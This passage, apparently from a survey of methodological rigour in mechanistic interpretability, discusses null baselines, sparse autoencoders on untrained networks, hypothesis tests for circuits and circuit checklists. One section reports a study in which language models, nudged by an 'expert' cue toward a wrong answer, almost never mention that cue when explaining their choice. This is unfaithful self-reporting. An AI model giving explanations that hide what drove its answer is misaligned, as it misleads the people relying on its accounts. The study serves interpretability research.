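The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the network has a single output and the connected part of every direction lies along the same line. Both directions fail with the short vectors, so the test cannot separate them in this network either way. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer's coordinates can make the misleading direction play the role of h3. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where an MLP has 768 outputs.

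Wu and colleagues also object that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore. A direction that faithfully represents a variable will therefore often have a disconnected part, which is not in itself a reason to doubt it. This is a good reason to judge a direction by how much of its effect remains when that part is removed, as Makelov and colleagues did in GPT-2.

Another objection is that a patch can halve the logit difference without changing the answer, for example by moving the probabilities of two names from 50.5% and 49.5% to 50.25% and 49.75%. A patch in the MLP cut the logit difference by 46.7% but on its own changed only 4.2% of answers. The patch still has a real effect, because at GPT-2's average logit difference, a fall of that size would cut the odds in favour of the right name from about 35 to 1 to about 7 to 1.

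The objection to the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and did not test it on others. Such a direction might only return the answer from the other prompt, which would be little evidence of how the model recalls facts. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

The two teams' measurements in GPT-2 agree. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching changed the answer as intended in about 4% of cases in the layer 8 MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Both teams conclude that the MLP carries little of the information about name position. The direction found there still has two possible explanations. The MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel, which the patch separates, or it might play no part in the task. Makelov and colleagues concede that they cannot rule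 out cancellation in any particular MLP, but they think it implausible that it happens in every MLP between two communicating components. The random-weight result supports them. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because all information at a position has to pass through it, and checking more than a direction's effect on the output.

### Random directions and shuffled labels

A direction can also affect the output for reasons unrelated to the variable it is supposed to represent. The controls in the studies above do not measure how much of an effect depends on that variable. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for measuring this, using the example of whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on what caused the answer.

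The models received multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen option X, which was always wrong. This cue raised the rate of answering X by 64 to 68 percentage points in the three main models. The models then had to explain why they chose X. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of explanations mentioned the cue, though it might still have influenced them without being mentioned.

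Eftekharizadeh looked for such an influence by comparing activations on prompts that differed only in which wrong option the cue named. A regression on these differences estimated a vector for each option, and subtracting one option's vector from another's gave a direction. One intervention erased the activation's position along this direction, and another replaced it with the position it had under the other cue. The effect of each intervention was the change it caused in the model's next-token probabilities just before the model began its explanation, on a scale from 0 for no change to 1 for the change produced by actually switching the cue.

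The study compared each direction with two nulls:

- **Covariance-matched direction:** a random direction drawn so that it varies in the same way as the model's activations at that point. It shows how much effect any typical direction would have.
- **Shuffled-label direction:** a direction fitted by the same regression to the same activations, after randomly relabelling the options in each training example. It shows how much effect the fitting procedure produces without correct information about which option the cue named.

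A direction met the standard if it passed three checks in the same run:

1. The 95% confidence interval for its effect excludes zero.
2. The null's effect is less than half as large as the real direction's, even at the upper end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval (Gate A).
3. The confidence interval for the null's effect lies between −0.10 and 0.10 (Gate B).

Eftekharizadeh fixed these rules before analysing the test data and used three seeds to generate the nulls. The table shows the results. R² measures how well the fitted vectors predicted the activation differences on unseen questions.

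| Model | R² | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.938 | Erasing: 0.0000 | No measurable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.972 | Replacing: 0.0001 | Effect negligible; failed |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.955 | Erasing: 0.0028 | Beat the matched direction; failed against shuffled labels |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.941 | Replacing: 0.0005 | Passed, but with larger edits than the nulls |

The Llama-3.2-3B result shows why the shuffled-label null was needed. The real direction beat the covariance-matched one in all three seeds, but the shuffled-label direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. At 70%, only about 0.0008 of the 0.0028 effect would depend on having the right labels. A study with only the covariance-matched control could have reported that the direction carried the cue's identity into the explanation.

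The two nulls differ in where their directions come from. A covariance-matched direction reflects all the variation in a model's activations, including variation from topic and wording. The regression uses only the differences caused by changing the cue, so even with scrambled labels its direction is a mixture of those differences and can fall in a part of activation space that responds to cues in general. The real direction has this advantage too, so if we compared it only with the matched direction, we would attribute its whole advantage to the cue's identity.

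Relabelling each example separately changes which pairs of options the regression compares, so the shuffled null differs from the real direction in more than the correctness of its labels. Gate B was also of little use, because every model passed it in every run. The largest effect of any real direction was 0.0028, far below the 0.10 that the gate allows for a null.

Directions of equal length can still produce edits of different sizes. In the two-dimensional example, erasing the position along v removes 5 from the Louvre activation and nothing from the Colosseum activation. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the size of the edits. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing along the shuffled-label direction typically made an edit 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real one, so edit size does not explain the result for that model. In Llama-3.2-1B, the model that passed, the edit along the real direction was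 roughly three times as large as the edit along the shuffled-label direction and twelve times as large as the edit along the matched direction, so the larger edit could explain the pass.

The answer under discussion was always X, so changing the cue from X to another option also changed whether the expert agreed with the model. Even a clean pass would therefore not have separated the effect of the option named from the effect of the expert's agreement.

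The same reasoning applies to patching whole components. When Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the answering stage into the explanation stage, the measured output changed by 0.194 if they came from a run with the original cue and by 0.189 if they came from a run with a different one. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations, regardless of the cue. Without the second figure, the first would look like evidence that the explanation uses the cue. The result is only limited evidence that the cue does not affect explanations, since it could do so through a route that the study did not test.

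### Interpretable features in untrained transformers

The studies above start with a variable and look for its direction. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for thousands of directions at once, without a list of variables. It is a small network that learns to reconstruct another network's activations through a very wide hidden layer in which only a few units, called latents, are active at a time. Each latent has its own direction, and the reconstruction is the sum

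activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …,

where d is a latent's direction and z is how strongly it is active, which is usually zero. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one recognisable concept, and they often check this by automatic scoring. A language model looks at texts that activate a latent and writes a description. Then a language model uses the description to judge which words in other texts should activate the latent.

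In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to three untrained versions of them. The first version had the models' original starting weights, the second had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the third had the same kind of random weights but kept the trained token embeddings. The autoencoders had 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and 32 latents could be active at a time. The researchers scored 100 latents per autoencoder.

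In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and untrained versions overlapped across layers, and measures of reconstruction quality were broadly similar. In the 70-million-parameter model, the untrained versions scored lower, which fits an earlier finding that the scores could separate trained from random one-layer transformers. As with induction heads, results from small models did not reliably predict results from larger ones.

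Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. Scores fell to about chance, even though the rest of the model was trained, probably because a word no longer had a consistent representation. A random transformer with fixed embeddings still gives the same word related activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a latent for that word that a language model can easily describe.

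Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, and the results support this explanation. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In the untrained versions, it stayed low, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that a latent reflects a learned computation. Comparing it with the score on an untrained network can show how much of the score depends on training.

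### Autoencoders with random parts

A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. It compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds. One fixed the latents' directions at random values, and another fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent. The third let the directions change during training but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or higher. Most of the experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents.

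Their headline figures show little difference between the restricted and ordinary autoencoders:

| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying a concept from a latent (chance is 0.50) | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last measure uses an intervention, such as changing the country the model associates with Paris but not the language. It shows that a causal test can also fail to distinguish learned directions from ones that stay close to random.

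"Random" is too strong a word for the third kind of autoencoder, which provided most of the close matches. Its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. At that limit, the direction has a component of 0.8 along its random start and 0.6 along a perpendicular direction set by training, so training can still change it considerably. Autoencoders with completely fixed parts did worse on several measures. They explained 0.58 to 0.60 of the variance, against 0.85 for the fully trained version, and those with fixed directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 at changing facts, against 0.72 to 0.74. Even so, in one comparison fixed random directions identified concepts as well as trained ones, with both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

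They also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK design recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none. Heap and colleagues used TopK autoencoders, so the high scores they found on untrained networks did not come from the designs that did worst here.

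Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the measures, not as proof that autoencoders fail, and suggest using the restricted versions as baselines for new designs. Clearly beating them would be better evidence that a design has learned real features. They did not test related designs that model a network's computations instead of its activations, such as the replacement model that Lindsey and colleagues used to study addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

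## Checklists and statistical tests proposed for circuit claims

The previous section described shuffled labels, random directions and untrained networks as controls for particular kinds of study. Several groups have proposed general rules based on such controls, so that anyone who claims to have found a circuit knows in advance what evidence to supply. Most of these rules test one explanation at a time, which is often not enough to choose between two.

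### Testing a circuit against an ideal

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turn the usual requirements for a circuit into hypothesis tests, which reject a null hypothesis only if the data would be very unlikely if it were true. Three of the tests check for the properties of an ideal circuit, which matches the network, produces all of the behaviour being studied and contains no unnecessary components.

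The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the full network's on each example. The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher about half the time, within a chosen tolerance. If either one scores higher much more often than the other, the researcher concludes that the two are not equivalent. The test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scored very slightly below the network on every example would fail.

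For the independence test, the researcher removes the circuit and scores the rest of the network on each example. Under the null hypothesis, these scores are unrelated to the full network's scores. Shi and colleagues measure the statistical dependence between the two lists of scores, then shuffle one list many times and measure it again each time. If the original dependence is larger than nearly all the values from shuffled lists, the remainder still holds information relevant to the task. In the earlier network with two redundant units, the circuit {h1} reproduces every output but would fail this test, because h2 still gives the right answers without h1.

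The minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary connections. To learn how much change is negligible, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections and record how much the score changes. Repeating this gives a distribution of changes for connections they assume are irrelevant. For each connection in the original circuit, the null hypothesis is that removing it changes the score more than a set share of the removals from the added paths do. If the test rejects this hypothesis for any connection, the circuit is not minimal. Each test could give a false alarm, so they divide the significance level by the number of connections tested.

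They applied the tests to six published circuits. (The caption of their results table contradicts the text about what a tick means, and the results here follow the text.)

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name prediction | Fail | Fail | Fail |
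| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits are known to be correct and they passed the tests, which suggests that the tests do not reject good circuits. None of the four circuits researchers had found in trained transformers passed all three tests. Removing 20% of the connections from two of them made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

All three null hypotheses assume that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes unless the data show otherwise. Suppose the equivalence test tolerates win rates between 40% and 60%, and the circuit's true win rate is 30%. If it wins on 3 of 10 examples, the researcher cannot reject the null hypothesis, because a circuit with a true rate of 40% would win 3 or fewer times 38% of the time. If it wins on 30 of 100 examples, the corresponding probability is 2.5%, and the circuit fails. A pass therefore means little without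 a large sample, and a circuit tested on few examples can look better than one tested on many.

Shi and colleagues also propose two tests that are more flexible and compare the circuit with random ones. In the sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than at most a set share of random circuits, such as 90%. The researcher needs evidence to reject this hypothesis, so a small sample no longer makes the circuit more likely to pass. The researcher also chooses which random circuits to use, which determines how hard the test is to pass. In any case, beating random circuits is much easier than beating a serious rival.

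### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 comparisons of pure noise would give about 500 false positives.

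*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the mistake in a language model. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT with random weights. Before any correction for the number of comparisons, some activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted the sentiment with some success. The correction should remove the correlations. The classifier's result is harder to interpret, because its accuracy may be well above chance but no better than the same classifier would achieve on any random network. As with the autoencoder scores in the previous section, its accuracy should be compared with that of a random network.

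The wider proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher first declares three things: the questions that the explanation should answer about the network, the kinds of explanation under consideration, and a measure of error. An explanation's risk is then

risk = average, over the questions, of the error between the explanation's answer and the network's.

The questions can include what the network would output after an intervention. If a network computes exclusive-or by the or/and method, and the only questions are its outputs on the four possible inputs, the or/and method and the "without" method both have a risk of 0. The patch described earlier adds a fifth question, for which the "without" method wrongly predicts an output of 0. If all five questions count equally, the "without" method then has a risk of 1/5 and the or/and method still has 0. The task is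 now identifiable, meaning that only one explanation has the lowest risk. Removing questions cannot separate two explanations that both have a risk of 0, because both would still answer every remaining question correctly.

The paper separates four problems that a single poor result can hide:

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate varies with the sample | A set of heads passes a threshold by luck | Confidence intervals and corrections for multiple tests |
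| No explanation of the chosen kind fits | A network with no circular embeddings gets a Clock or Pizza label | Report the risk that remains |
| Several explanations fit equally well | One exclusive-or network has thousands of interpretations | More discriminating interventions, or fewer admissible explanations |
| The measurement is not about the claim | A classifier can read a concept from activations, so the network is said to use it | Null networks, or a weaker claim |

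If several explanations remain, researchers should report all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily. They should also test each finding against a null that matches the claim. For instance, re-randomising one block of layers can show whether the finding depends on what that block learned. The test need not take much compute. If a trained network scores higher than each of 20 null networks, the p-value is 1/21, which is below 5%.

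The last row of the table resembles Joshi and colleagues' rule that intervening on a component does not show that it is *the* mechanism. Observing activations supports an even weaker claim, that the component and the behaviour are associated. A researcher who follows this rule may have to report a narrower result but does not need to run new experiments.

### Guaranteeing that a circuit is stable

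A circuit can also depend on the examples used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reduces this dependence by deleting each example at random with probability p, running a circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeating this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit only if the method selects it in more than a share τ of the runs. The circuit leaves out both components that the method rarely selects and those on which the runs disagree.

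The procedure comes with a guarantee, at 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or replacing up to r examples would not change any of the certified decisions, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

The image-network experiments mostly used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives a radius of 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one of the 50 images per class. The GPT-2 small experiments reached a radius of 59 by deleting 99% of the examples in each run. With only 100 prompts per task, a run would include one prompt on average, and more than a third of the runs would include none (0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37). It is hard to say what stability across such runs shows about the model.

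Anani and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure with 40 seeds for each of 100 image classes. On average, two circuits for the same class shared 97.3% of the components that appeared in either, and the share stayed above 95% for the ten least stable classes. However, the seeds changed only which images the procedure deleted, not the trained network, so the test shows that the procedure is repeatable but not that a retrained network would contain a similar circuit.

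The guarantee does not cover the other choices in the analysis. Anani and colleagues certified circuits in one image network using three ways of scoring components. At their most accurate sizes, the circuits kept 34%, 50% and 59% of the components. All three have the same guarantee, so it cannot help a researcher choose between them.

A certified circuit can also be stable without being faithful to the network. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, certified circuits classified 95% of images correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. On photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the certified circuits scored 94% and the network 7%. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. An explanation of this network should reproduce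 its mistakes too, although the circuits' high accuracy may be useful for building a better classifier.

### A checklist and what it reads

Lan and colleagues argue that the field needs shared guidelines for auditing studies, which researchers would debate and revise on a public platform, partly because useful criticism gets lost. In an online comment, for example, a researcher reported testing the name-prediction circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method that replaces activations wherever the explanation implies that doing so should not matter. The circuit recovered only fractions of the original logit difference.

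One set of proposed guidelines includes testing a method on compiled networks before using it on opaque ones, and rejecting any explanation that still holds when labels or weights are randomised. The same researchers also tried out a ten-item checklist for claims to have found a minimal circuit. A language model read a written explanation of a toy name-prediction circuit and judged whether it contained evidence for each item, such as sufficiency, necessity, results on held-out data and comparison with null baselines. The explanation met eight items but lacked evidence of testing several seeds and of exploring ties during pruning.

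The missing check on ties matters because pruning removes the least important component at each step. If units h1 and h2 are redundant, removing h1 first leaves the circuit {h2}, and vice versa. Unless the researcher tries both orders, the reader sees one minimal circuit and has no reason to suspect another.

The language model judged only the text, and nobody reran any experiments on the circuit. A tick therefore means only that the explanation reports some evidence of the right kind. An auditor would need the code and the data to check whether that evidence is sound.

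### Applying the rules to the permutation networks

Lan and colleagues' main example of the confusion that guidelines could prevent is the dispute over the permutation networks, in which one team proposed matrix multiplication and another proposed cosets. Applying the rules above to the evidence that the two teams published gives these results:

| Rule | Matrix account | Coset account |
|---|---|---|
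| Circuit is faithful, necessary and minimal | Same result as for cosets | Same result as for matrices |
| Finding holds across seeds | Pass | Pass |
| Finding is absent before the network generalises | Probable pass | Pass |
| Claim is no stronger than the evidence | Fail | Fail |
| Test fails where the mechanism is absent | Fail | Fail |
| Account predicts the logits of every candidate | Partly | No prediction |

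The tests of Shi and colleagues could not have distinguished between the two explanations, because both describe the same hidden neurons but differ on what those neurons compute. Checking more seeds would not have helped either, because both teams had already trained dozens of networks and the patterns they reported were real. A certificate of stability would have added little, since both teams could test the network on every input.

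Applying Joshi and colleagues' rule would have revealed that Chughtai and colleagues had not measured the multiplication itself beyond the sign, and that Stander and colleagues had not shown how the coset neurons combine to favour the right answer.

A test on a null network would have been a more specific warning, as tests on networks that add modulo 53 later were for the coset account. The equivalent control for the matrix account is a network built by hand from the 25 coset tests. Its activations would contain the matrix of the product even though the network does no matrix multiplication.

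Only the final row allows a direct comparison of the accounts, because it applies the same test to both. The matrix account predicts the logits from characters, while the coset account does not specify the output weights precisely enough to predict the logits. The matrix account does better on this measure but leaves about 15% of the variance unexplained, which is a reason to look for a third account. Choosing the better of two explanations is therefore separate from deciding whether either is good enough, and a researcher who considers only two candidates can easily confuse the two tasks.

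*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that makes circuits easier to compare by storing the results of 13 circuit-finding methods in one format and applying the same six checks to each. The paper reports several checks because changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of the circuit-finding methods. The researcher still has to decide what to do when the checks disagree.

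### Objections to common rules

Lan and colleagues themselves warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. In their imagined example, a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks uses sensible altered prompts and clear baselines, and auditors reproduce its main results with new seeds. But the study measures success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors switch to the logit difference, several components that had looked important have little effect or the opposite effect, and the central claim no longer holds. A study can therefore satisfy nearly every item and still be wrong, so the number of items it satisfies is a poor measure of its quality. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to be one consideration among many, and say that nobody should rely on an audit system before researchers have tested and refined it.

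Another objection is that practical success is enough, so an explanation that lets a researcher steer a model may not need to pass a formal test. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define successful steering and check it on representative cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if it has no null to compare with.

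Rules could also discourage new ideas in a young field. Lan and colleagues propose minimal requirements that researchers can revise. The statistical proposal exempts exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses rather than test them. These concessions are reasonable as long as papers label exploratory results as such.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* holds that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose. Once a researcher has chosen the questions to answer, the kinds of explanation to consider and the measure of error, it is an objective matter which explanation does best. But the researcher can make those choices to favour a preferred account, and the paper's proposal only requires that the choices be visible.

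Even with honest choices, there may be no single best circuit. The circuits {h1} and {h2} are equally small and equally faithful, and swapping the two units turns one into the other, so neither is preferable on grounds of simplicity. Either circuit is enough for predicting the network's outputs, but someone who plans to delete h1 needs to know that h2 exists, so reporting only one circuit would mislead them.
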